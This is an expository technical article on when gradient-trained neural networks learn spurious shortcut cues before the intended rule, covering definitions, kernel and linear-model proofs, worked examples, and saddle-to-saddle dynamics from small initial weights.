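# When Gradient Training Learns Shortcuts Before Structured Solutions, Without Explicit Regularisation

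## What it means for training to reach a shortcut first

Shortcut learning means that a model predicts labels from a cue that happens to accompany them in the training data, instead of from whatever determines them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named the phenomenon. Its examples include image classifiers that recognise a cow on grassland but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image.

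Researchers can watch this happen during training with Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or forest. Among the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

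Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, and measured its accuracy separately on the four combinations of bird and background. After one pass through the training data, average accuracy was already 93.8% (with the combinations weighted as in training), but accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. After 300 passes, accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%. The network learned to use the background early, and it learned to use the bird later and only partly. This is only an illustration, because the network started from pretrained weights and the training included a small penalty on the size of the weights.

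A *shortcut solution* is a predictor that relies on a cue correlated with the label in training but not part of the rule that produces the label. A *structured solution* is a predictor that follows that rule, so it still works when the cue is absent or reversed. In Waterbirds, the shortcut solution uses the background and the structured solution uses the bird. Two other data sets are common in this literature. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, with blond or dark hair as the label and gender as the cue. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes a two-class version in which the label is whether the digit is below 5 and the colours are red and green.

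Researchers have not agreed on one formal definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues sort existing definitions into three kinds, which treat shortcuts as features that fail when the data distribution shifts, features whose link to the label is not causal, or features that small adversarial changes can break. Their own definition compares two features by how far each misleads a given model. They prove that, under this definition, any classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut, so the definition cannot separate shortcut learning from ordinary error.

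The definition used here is closer to the causal kind, and it requires someone to know the intended rule, which is not always possible. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in images where shape, number of white pixels and location all gave the right answer, and the network learned to use location. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule, although people expect it to be. When researchers construct the data, they fix the rule in advance, which is a large part of why such data is attractive for proofs and controlled experiments.

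### The claim as a statement about time

Testing whether a network uses the shortcut or the rule requires examples on which the two disagree. The *conflict share*, q, is the fraction of training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. In Waterbirds q is 0.05, so a network that uses only the background scores 95% on data like the training set and looks like a good classifier. *Balanced data* are test data in which the shortcut is right on half the examples. The same network scores 50% on balanced data, while one that follows the rule scores 100%.

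For a task with two labels, the distance between a network and a solution is the share of balanced examples on which their predictions differ. The *hitting time* of a solution is the first training step at which the network comes within a stated distance ε of it, or infinity if that never happens. Let S be the hitting time of the shortcut and R that of the structured solution. The claim is that S < R with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights and the order of the data. Truong and Truong (2026) have to assume something of this sort in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, and they call the conditions for it in deep networks without a penalty an open problem.

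If ε is below one quarter, the network cannot be within ε of both solutions at once. The two solutions disagree on half of all balanced examples, and on each of these the network's prediction matches exactly one of them. Its distances from the two solutions therefore add up to at least one half.

The starting weights matter much more. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained the same image network many times with plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, changing the scale of the random starting weights. At one batch size, every setting fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The experiment had no designed shortcut, but it shows that two runs can fit the same labels and end with quite different predictors. A claim about hitting times therefore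 has to specify how the starting weights are distributed, including their scale.

Some published results come closer to this form than others. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measure R in practice by counting the passes through the data until the network's correlation with the true rule on balanced data reaches 0.95, which for two labels means 97.5% agreement. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that after a specified number of steps, with high probability over starting weights and batches, a two-layer network is right on nearly all examples where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on nearly all where it conflicts. This puts an upper limit on S. They derive the ordering from their analysis of the earlier steps, in which the weight on the cue grows exponentially and outgrows everything else.

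*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves the weaker result that the network learns the cue faster than the rule during some initial interval. This does not by itself imply S < R, because the interval may end before the network is close to either solution.

Some runs also have no clean order. Qiu and colleagues found that with "staircase" functions, whose harder terms build on easier ones, networks learn the cue and the rule at the same time. Such a network may rely on the cue for a long time without coming within ε of the pure shortcut. S is then infinite, and the claim that training reached the shortcut first is false, even though the cue has done harm.

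People often confuse the claim that the network learns the shortcut first with two others: that the shortcut dominates the final network, and that the network never abandons it. "First" means S < R. "Dominates" means that when training stops, the network follows the cue on most of the examples where cue and rule conflict, so whether the shortcut dominates can depend on the stopping time. "Never abandons" means that R is infinite, so no amount of further training brings the network to the rule.

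The first of these can hold without the others. On Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues found that colour was dominant at the start of training and the digit was dominant later. After one pass through the training data, the Waterbirds network classified nearly all images in the worst group by their background. By the end, it had at least 60% accuracy on every combination of bird and background, so it was classifying most conflicting images by the bird.

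A network can also stop using a shortcut in its predictions while still representing it internally. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of networks that had already learned the rule well, and could still recover the cue from the layer below. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that, when q stays constant, the network likewise eventually learns the rule but keeps the part that detects the cue.

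### Perfect and imperfect shortcuts

A shortcut is *perfect* when q = 0, meaning that no training label contradicts the cue, and *imperfect* when q is above 0. This difference can greatly affect how well a network performs without the cue. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the border colour to indicate the class. When the colour was right in 95% of training images, the network classified 58.5% of borderless images correctly. When the colour was always right, accuracy fell to 10.2%, about the same as guessing. They used a penalty on the weights throughout training, but it did not prevent this failure.

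With q = 0, the shortcut and the structured solution assign identical labels to every training example, so they have the same training error. Which one the network learns depends on the optimiser, the architecture and the starting weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines shortcut bias for this situation, as a preference for the easier of several cues that would each allow 100% accuracy, a definition that would exclude Waterbirds.

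When q is above 0, a network that uses only the cue still makes errors, which keep its average loss above zero. Suppose the network outputs +m when the cue points to the label +1 and −m when it points to −1, and training uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)), where y is the true label and f the output. The average loss is (1 − q) log(1 + e^(−m)) + q log(1 + e^m), which is smallest at m = log((1 − q)/q). For q = 0.05, m ≈ 2.9 and the loss is about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a network that always outputs zero. So in a task like Waterbirds, using the background alone removes roughly seven tenths of the initial loss, and the network can reduce the remaining 0.20 only by using something else.

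A network that has learned the shortcut need not go on to learn the rule. When the training set is finite, it can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. At the end of training, the Waterbirds network classified 100% of its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%. Memorising doesn't help when every step draws fresh examples, as in the setting that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse. There the shortcut alone has a higher loss than the rule whenever q is above 0, and the natural quantity to measure is the delay between S and R. If the shortcut is perfect, R may be infinite, in which case there is no finite delay to measure. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers a case in between, where q is positive but shrinks towards 0 as the number of input coordinates grows.

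### Gradient training with and without a penalty

Gradient descent changes the weights θ in small steps that lower the loss L, following θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient ∇L from a small random batch of examples at each step. *Gradient flow* is the limit of very small steps, given by the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). It is much easier to analyse, but it leaves out any effects of finite steps and random batches. Training slows down if it passes near a *saddle*, a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss.

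How far the weights move during training also matters. In the *kernel regime*, they move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In the *feature-learning regime*, the hidden layers change substantially, usually starting from small weights. An argument about which features the hidden layers learn first therefore has no direct counterpart in the kernel regime.

Most work on this subject uses one of two loss functions. The squared loss, (y − f)², pulls the output towards the label and penalises overshooting it. The cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss above, depends on the *margin*, the network's output multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1). When the prediction is right, the margin is positive and grows with the network's confidence.

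Under cross-entropy, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the output has magnitude 1/(1 + e^margin), which is about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at −3. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that agree with the cue have small gradients, while the few that conflict with it have gradients about twenty times as large at these margins. If the shortcut is perfect, no examples conflict with it, so the whole gradient shrinks as the margins grow, including any part that would have taught the network the rule.

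*Explicit regularisation* is a penalty added to the training loss or update. The usual one is weight decay, which Truong and Truong write as the term 2λθ(t) in the update θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(∇L(θ(t)) + 2λθ(t)), where λ sets its strength. This term shrinks the weights a little at each step, regardless of the data.

*Implicit bias* is the preference among solutions that comes from the optimiser, architecture and starting weights, with no added penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* that, in linear models and some simple networks, gradient descent provably converges to the solution with the smallest weights or the largest margin among those that fit the data. There is no comparably clean result for deep non-linear networks. Finite steps and batch noise also have a regularising effect, even without a penalty. Das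 and colleagues treat these effects as extra terms in the loss that vanish only in the limit of gradient flow.

### What counts as simple

Most explanations of why S should be smaller than R appeal to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to learn simple functions first or to end with them. These are two different tendencies, and "simple" is also ambiguous.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses two terms from earlier work by Hermann and colleagues. *Predictivity* is how well a feature predicts the label, which for the shortcut equals 1 − q. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. The distinction is useful because a network can favour a less predictive feature that is more available. But availability can't explain why the network learned a feature early if that early learning is the only evidence for it. It has to be measured beforehand,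 for instance by how well a linear readout can decode the feature from the untrained network, or by how long the feature takes to learn on its own.

Researchers have proposed several measures of simplicity that do not depend on watching the training run in question:

- Rank, or the number of hidden units needed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, call a network simple in this sense when its output depends on only a few directions in the input space.
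- Frequency, meaning how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes.
- Degree, for functions of bits coded as +1 and −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) uses the resulting degree, the size of the largest product in the sum, as a measure of how non-linear the function is.
- Description length, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Nobody can calculate this exactly in general, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, substitute the compressed size of the function's full table of outputs.

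Frequency and degree are closely related. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) explains that a parity of k bits is the analogue, for functions of bits, of a wave with frequency k. Degree and description length, however, can disagree about which function is simpler. For example, suppose the inputs have twenty bits, function A is the product of all twenty, and function B uses the first ten to look up its output in a table of 1,024 random bits. A has degree 20, the highest possible, and B has degree at most 10, so B is simpler by degree. But A is far simpler by description length, because one line of code computes it, while almost any table for B takes about 1,024 bits to write down.

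Most proofs about shortcuts concern carefully constructed functions, for which the choice of measure can reverse a prediction. Paren expects the measures to agree in most other practical cases, which may well be right for photographs. For the product of all the bits, the evidence goes against description length. The function has a short description, but *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) reports that standard training methods fail on it at moderately large input sizes. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem fits the measure by degree, since their cue is a single input coordinate (degree 1) and their rule is the exclusive-or of two others (degree 2).

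## Proofs for linear and kernel models

If a model's features are fixed and the loss is squared error, gradient training has an exact solution, which gives the order in which the model learns different parts of the label. Suppose the output is f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features that training leaves unchanged. There are n training examples, the loss is the average of ½(y − f)², and r is the list of the n errors y − f. Gradient flow then gives

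dr/dt = −ηKr,

where K is the n × n matrix with entries φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)/n. The product φ(x)·φ(x′) is the model's *kernel*, a measure of how similar two inputs are. Because K is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ, which K only rescales, each by its eigenvalue λᵢ. Projecting the equation onto vᵢ gives

vᵢ·r(t) = e^(−ηλᵢt) vᵢ·r(0),

with t counted in steps. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training set, and it shrinks at its own rate, whatever the others do. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue disappears ten times as fast, and one with eigenvalue zero never shrinks. For finite steps the factor is (1 − ηλᵢ)^t, so the order is the same as long as the learning rate is small.

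### When a neural network has a fixed kernel

Outside the kernel regime, a neural network's features change during training, but *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that its training can be written in the same form. The kernel is ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), where the gradients of the output are taken with respect to the weights. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. When K is built from this kernel, the equation for r holds for any smooth network under gradient flow, except that K changes as the weights move. The paper also proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, provided each layer's input is divided by the square root of its width, so the exact solution applies in that limit.

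In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that, below a threshold learning rate, a network of large but finite width stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights, with a gap of order one over the square root of the width. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps and found that the relative change in the kernel was roughly inversely proportional to the width.

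The conditions are demanding. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists infinite width, independent random starting weights, extra scaling factors, an infinitesimal learning rate and weights that barely move. But *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that almost any smooth model, however narrow, trains like a linear one if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant α, because the weights then move only by an amount of order 1/α. In the paper's experiments, image-recognition networks performed worse in this regime, so their usual success probably doesn't come from it.

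### Low frequencies first

The best-known consequence of the eigenvalue ordering is *spectral bias*, the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which networks trained on sums of waves fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the higher ones had up to ten times the amplitude.

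Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly around a circle, where the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalue at frequency k falls as 1/k², so the learning time should grow as k². In four experiments, the measured exponents were between 1.94 and 2.15. Two of these used deep networks, with five and ten hidden layers, although the calculation covers only shallow, very wide networks. In another run, a network fitted the frequency-4 part of a function after 50 passes through the data but needed about 22,000 passes to fit the frequency-14 part as well. The k² law predicts a ratio of only about 12, so this run is poor support for the law.

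They also found that the eigenvalues are zero for odd frequencies of 3 or more when a two-layer network has no bias terms (constants added to each hidden unit's input), so the network cannot represent those frequencies. Given points from cos(3θ), it learned a curve made of even frequencies, which passed through every point but was badly wrong in between.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved the ordering for two-layer networks of large but finite width, under conditions on the number of examples. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the eigenvectors correspond to polynomials of increasing degree. The paper's lower bound on the eigenvalue for degree k is about d^(1−k), where d is the input dimension.

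These results would explain S < R if the cue were a low-frequency or low-degree function of the input and the rule had a higher frequency or degree. But they assume evenly distributed inputs and leave out how often the cue is right. A smaller example includes both the cue's strength and its reliability.

### A cue and a rule in two coordinates

Let each input have two coordinates, (A·y, B·z). The first is the label y = ±1 multiplied by A. The second is a cue z = ±1 multiplied by B, and z disagrees with y on a share q of the examples, so the correlation between them is 1 − 2q. The model is f = w₁Ay + w₂Bz, and both weights start at zero. Write u = Aw₁ for the contribution of the rule to the output and v = Bw₂ for that of the cue. From here on, t means step size times number of steps, so η drops out. Gradient flow on the average squared loss gives

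du/dt = A²(1 − u − (1 − 2q)v)

dv/dt = B²((1 − 2q)(1 − u) − v).

At the start u = v = 0, so u grows at rate A² and v at rate B²(1 − 2q). The shortcut therefore contributes more to the early output if and only if B²(1 − 2q) > A². The cue's strength is squared in this condition, while its reliability contributes only a factor of at most 1. The logistic loss gives the same condition because its gradient at zero output is half as large in both coordinates.

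With A = 1, B = 2 and q = 0.05, the starting rates are 1 for the rule and 3.6 for the cue. The matrix of average products of the coordinates has diagonal entries of 1 and 4 and off-diagonal entries of 1.8. Its eigenvalues, about 4.84 and 0.157, are also the only non-zero eigenvalues of K. Solving the equations gives the following values.

| t | Rule's contribution u | Cue's contribution v | Margin where cue is right | Margin where cue is wrong |
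|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.93 | −0.40 |
| 2.95 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The cue's contribution peaks at t ≈ 0.73. By then the errors on the 95% of examples where the cue is right are nearly gone, and the rule's growth rate has fallen from 1 to 0.14. The small eigenvalue controls the rest of training. The rule overtakes the cue at t ≈ 2.9, about step 295 at a learning rate of 0.01, and the cue then fades without any regularisation penalty.

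The prediction is the sign of uy + vz, so it follows whichever contribution is larger in magnitude. The model agrees with the shortcut on every example until the crossing, and with the rule on every example afterwards. S is the first step and R is the step where the crossing occurs, so S < R holds exactly.

For small q, the smaller eigenvalue is approximately 4qA²B²/(A² + B²), so the delay grows roughly as 1/q. At q = 0.005 the crossing comes at t ≈ 29, ten times as late. At q = 0 the smaller eigenvalue is zero, so training stops at u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, and the model keeps following the cue whenever the cue and the rule disagree.

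### Why the preference can outlast training

In the example, the cue disappears because the first coordinate gives the label perfectly. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a more general result for linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measured reliance on the cue by replacing the informative part of each input with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varied with the original label. If there is no penalty and the data determine the weights uniquely, this reliance is zero on average over the label noise. A ridge penalty, the linear-regression form of weight decay, brings it back.

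They also studied a model with random non-linear features in which only the last layer is trained. When this model has many more parameters than examples, it behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when trained without one. The strength of this effective penalty depends on the number of parameters.

Input noise can have the same effect. If both coordinates of the example carry independent noise of variance s, the final weights match those from noiseless inputs with a ridge penalty of strength s. With A = 1, B = 2 and q = 0.05, the cue's contribution stays larger permanently if s exceeds about 0.29. At that threshold, the first coordinate alone would give the right label about 97% of the time, against 95% for the cue. The model can therefore end up relying more on the less predictive coordinate because noise affects it less.

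In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed the effect for clustered data. Each cluster k makes up a share πₖ of the data and has mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and the label depends almost entirely on the cluster. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on water would form a heavy cluster and waterbirds on land a light one. For a linear network with perpendicular cluster means, the direction towards cluster k has eigenvalue πₖ‖μₖ‖² plus the average variance, so directions towards heavy clusters converge first.

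They also calculated the weight on each direction after training with squared loss. Its size is

πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (average variance + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

If the variance is zero, πₖ cancels and heavy and light clusters have equal influence, but at any positive variance the heavy clusters have more. For example, suppose there are four clusters with means of length 1, two with 47.5% of the data each and two with 2.5% each (q = 0.05). At a variance of 0.04, the weights are 0.92 for the heavy clusters and 0.38 for the light ones. The model would then misclassify about 9% of new examples from the light clusters and fewer than 0.1% of those from the heavy ones. More training would not help, because no linear predictor has a lower squared loss on data of this kind.

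One weakness of this argument is that it equates the shortcut with the heavy clusters. In a heavy cluster the cue and the rule agree, so the direction towards the cluster's mean contains both. The theorem shows that the model learns common combinations first, which is not quite the same as learning the cue first.

An earlier result also depends on the size of the variance. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) analysed wide two-layer networks and proved that features that are more available have a special advantage in ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs, but not in linear networks. They assumed a very small covariance to make the integrals tractable. Lim and colleagues object that real clusters are spread out, and that the assumption removes the effect they found in linear networks. The objection seems right for the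 trained model, but it matters less for the order of learning, because in the two-coordinate example a linear model still passes through the shortcut solution during training even without noise.

Other researchers have blamed shortcuts on margin maximisation, which cross-entropy training tends to produce. Lim and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the square of the output, which keeps margins small. With squared loss, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the decision boundary does not move. With cross-entropy, a very strong penalty moves the boundary to where squared loss would have put it, which already favours the heavy clusters. Controlling the margin therefore does not remove the preference in their model, though how much margin maximisation adds to it remains open.

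The evidence from non-linear networks is weaker. It comes from comparing how well the true labels and "shortcut labels" align with the leading eigenvectors of the network's current kernel. In a two-layer ReLU network on Colored MNIST, the shortcut labels were better aligned by 0.098 ± 0.013 after 1,000 steps with cross-entropy. In a ResNet-18, the gap was 0.020 ± 0.016 on CelebA and 0.015 ± 0.045 on Waterbirds, where it was indistinguishable from zero. With squared loss, the Waterbirds gap was clearer, at 0.018 ± 0.008.

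The shortcut labels for the two photographic datasets were chosen by looking at the trained network's predictions, so the comparison is partly circular. All the networks had a small weight decay, and the ResNet-18 was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This pretraining can reverse the result. On photographs of dogs and cats where colour was the cue, the kernel of an untrained ResNet-18 was better aligned with the shortcut labels, while the pretrained network's kernel was better aligned with the true labels, and that network relied on them more.

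### Early separation of the examples

The results so far either assume a fixed kernel or describe the end of training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that a two-layer non-linear network is nearly linear during the first steps of training, though it may not stay that way. They assumed that each input is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise, and that the network's width and the number of examples both grow slightly faster than the number of input coordinates d.

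In this first phase, the core feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared length times the share of examples in the class. The spurious feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared length times the difference between its shares in the two classes. If the classes are equally common and the cue is equally reliable in both, the spurious feature leads exactly when B²(1 − 2q) > A², where A and B are the lengths of the core and spurious features. This is the same condition as before, but for a network with non-linear hidden units.

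The outputs on the two kinds of example therefore move apart. Outputs on examples that agree with the cue move quickly towards the correct label, while outputs on examples that conflict with it are held back or pushed the wrong way. When Yang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on Colored MNIST with q = 0.005, colour almost completely determined its output during the first two passes through the data. They then grouped the images by output, which let them find the conflicting images without being told which they were, and sampled the small groups more often. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 0.0% under ordinary training to 83.0%, which would have been hard to achieve if the outputs had not separated.

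A second theorem applies after about (d log d)/η steps, when the nearly linear phase has converged. If the noise-to-signal ratio (the noise in a feature divided by the feature's length) is much smaller for the spurious feature than for the core feature, the core feature contributes almost nothing to the output on the majority examples. The theorem requires the share of conflicting examples to approach zero as the dataset grows, so it does not cover a constant q.

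Yang and colleagues also argue, without proof, that the network keeps the cue for the rest of training because the cue already brings the loss on the majority close to zero. In the two-coordinate example, the majority is also nearly fitted by t = 0.73, but the cue still fades because the conflicting 5% of examples have large errors.

### When the preferred group changes

A linear classifier's training can be tracked exactly from start to finish if the input has very many coordinates. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari et al., NeurIPS 2024) does this for stochastic gradient descent with squared loss and a fresh example at every step. The data form two clusters with opposite means and variance Δ, and each example's label depends on which side of a plane it lies on. In the version with a shortcut, both clusters have the same plane, but most examples in one cluster are positive and most in the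 other are negative, so the cluster is a good predictor of the label.

The classifier aligns with the line between the clusters over a time of 1/(η(v + Δ)), where v is the squared length of the means, and with the true rule over a time of 1/(ηΔ). These times are the reciprocals of two eigenvalues, as in the cluster formula above. In the main illustration, v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, so aligning with the rule takes 161 times as long. The cue alone gives the right label for 90% of examples. The classifier aligns almost perfectly with the cue, stays there for a while, and then aligns almost perfectly with the rule.

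The two settings assign labels differently, which explains why this result appears to conflict with the finding that noisy clusters leave a permanent preference. In Jain and colleagues' setting, the label depends on the exact position of the input, so variation within a cluster carries the information needed to learn the rule. Lim and colleagues use labels that depend on the cluster, so variation within it only interferes with learning. Even without a penalty, whether a linear model stops relying on its shortcut therefore depends on how labels are assigned as well as on q.

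The classifier's preference can also change more than once. When the two groups have slightly different rules and zero means, the group with the larger variance improves faster at first. With a small learning rate, the group with the larger product of data share and standard deviation ends up with the lower loss. If these are different groups, their loss curves cross.

If the means are not zero, an even earlier phase favours the group whose labels the cue predicts best. In one case, training first favoured a group with 75% of the data and variance 0.1, then a group with variance 0.5, and finally the first group again. Jain and colleagues reproduced both the single crossing and this double crossing with a two-layer ReLU network that had to detect rotated digits, averaging over 100 runs. The group a model favours early in training may therefore be a poor predictor of which it will favour later.

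### What fixed features leave out

All the exact results above depend on features that stay fixed or barely change during the period studied. This matters most when the rule needs features the model lacks at the start. Suppose the label is the product of two independent coordinates, as in the exclusive-or rule of LaBonte and Muthukumar. The average product of the label with either coordinate is zero, so a linear model starting from zero gets no gradient towards the rule, however long it trains.

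A very wide ReLU network does better without learning new features. Jacot and colleagues proved that its kernel has no zero eigenvalues on a finite set of distinct inputs of length 1, so it can eventually fit any labels, including those of the examples that conflict with the cue. It can fit these examples without finding the rule, as the curve fitted to cos(3θ) shows. Fitting them can also be extremely slow. If the eigenvalues are as small as the lower bound of Cao and colleagues, a degree-4 part of the label takes about a million times as long to learn as a degree-1 part when inputs have 100 coordinates. A network that learns suitable features, as can happen when training starts from small weights, need not be this slow.

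Some kernel proofs also assume that the two features are processed separately. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* assumes that the network is a sum of two parts with no shared weights, one receiving only the core features and the other only the spurious ones. This is true by construction in the two-coordinate example, and the cue can slow learning of the rule there only by reducing the remaining error. In an ordinary network, both features pass through the same hidden units. LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the cue then competes with the exclusive-or rule inside the network and eventually suppresses it, which cannot happen when the error along each eigenvector shrinks independently.

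## Proofs for networks that start with small weights

The kernel results apply when the weights barely move, but weights that start tiny must grow many times over before the network can fit the data. The order of learning then depends on how strongly each part of the input correlates with the label and how many hidden units a solution needs, neither of which a fixed kernel takes into account.

The simplest example is a linear network with one hidden unit, whose output is f = vux. A small change in either weight changes the output in proportion to the other weight, so both gradients are zero when u and v are zero, whatever the data. But if x correlates positively with the label, increasing both weights together lowers the loss. Zero is therefore a saddle, and training from tiny weights starts close to it, where gradients are tiny and the loss plateaus.

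In *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, training leaves this saddle, quickly fits part of the data, slows down near another saddle, leaves that one, and so on. Each departure adds one or a few effective units to the network.

### Growth from a tiny start

Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of xy is s. Gradient flow on the average of ½(y − vux)² gives

dv/dt = (s − uv)u

du/dt = (s − uv)v.

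If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and their product a = uv obeys

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation. While a is small it grows exponentially at rate 2s, and later it levels off at s. Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

which reaches half its final value at

t = (1/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1).

When a network has several inputs and outputs, the correlations between inputs and outputs form a matrix. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components, each of which pairs one input direction with one output direction and has its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the starting weights line up with these directions, each component follows its own logistic equation. For strengths of 3 and 1, the times are as follows.

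| Starting value a₀ | Strong component half learned | Weak component half learned | Share of the weak component learned when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | t = 1.72 | t = 4.61 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | t = 0.56 | t = 1.10 | 25% |

With the tiny initial weights, the network learns the strong component almost completely before the weak one has any visible effect. With the larger initial weights, it learns them in the same order, but the two periods of learning overlap so much that the loss has no plateau between them.

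On the same data, a single layer of weights starting from zero learns both components at the same relative rate. Each component obeys da/dt = s − a, so both are half learned at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The eigenvalues of a fixed kernel depend only on the inputs, which here are equally large in every direction, so they don't predict which component is learned first. With two layers and small initial weights, the speed at which each component is learned depends on the strength of its correlation with the output.

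### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extended this picture beyond linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They treat a layer as a sum of units, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide over an image) or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that copy information from selected positions in a text). They measure simplicity by the number of units a solution needs, which is the rank for linear networks and the number of kinks in the function for ReLU networks.

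By their theorem on *embedded fixed points*, if a narrow network is at a point where its gradient is zero, any wider network of the same kind can compute the same function at a point where its gradient is also zero. One construction copies a unit and splits its output weight between the original and the copy. Another adds a unit that outputs zero. ReLU units also allow rescaled copies, and linear units allow any combination of existing units. The best solution available to a one-unit network therefore corresponds to a point of zero gradient in every wider network. Under mild conditions this point is a saddle, because the extra units can lower the loss further.

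A second theorem concerns *invariant manifolds*, sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is on them. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and a network of a hundred identical units can only ever compute what one unit can. ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional, and a unit whose weights start at exactly zero keeps them there if zero weights make its output zero.

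Zhang and colleagues left open whether their list of invariant manifolds is complete. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, partly answered this by proving that, in generic two-layer networks with a smooth (analytic) activation, every manifold that confines training regardless of the data and the loss comes from a symmetry of the architecture, such as swapping two hidden units. Their proof does not cover ReLU units, or manifolds that exist only for a particular training set. They also showed that, in a generic model that is linear in its weights, the only manifold that confines training regardless of the data and the loss is the whole weight space, so this kind of stage has no counterpart in the kernel regime.

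Zhang and colleagues' theorems on fixed points and manifolds hold for deep networks and any training set. They show that paths exist from the saddles of narrower networks to the saddles of wider ones. But random starting weights almost never lie exactly on such a path, so we need a further argument to explain why training stays near one.

### Why training stays near a narrow network

For this step, Zhang and colleagues analysed two-layer networks with squared loss and found two mechanisms. In one, which occurs in linear networks, the data cause a separation between directions. While the weights are near zero, the strength-s component of every unit's weights grows as e^(st), so the strongest component soon becomes much larger than the others. If the starting weights are Gaussian with a small standard deviation ε, by the time the strongest component reaches order 1, the rest are of order ε^(1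 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. For strengths of 3 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.05. The weights of all the hidden units now point in nearly the same direction, and the network computes roughly what one unit could.

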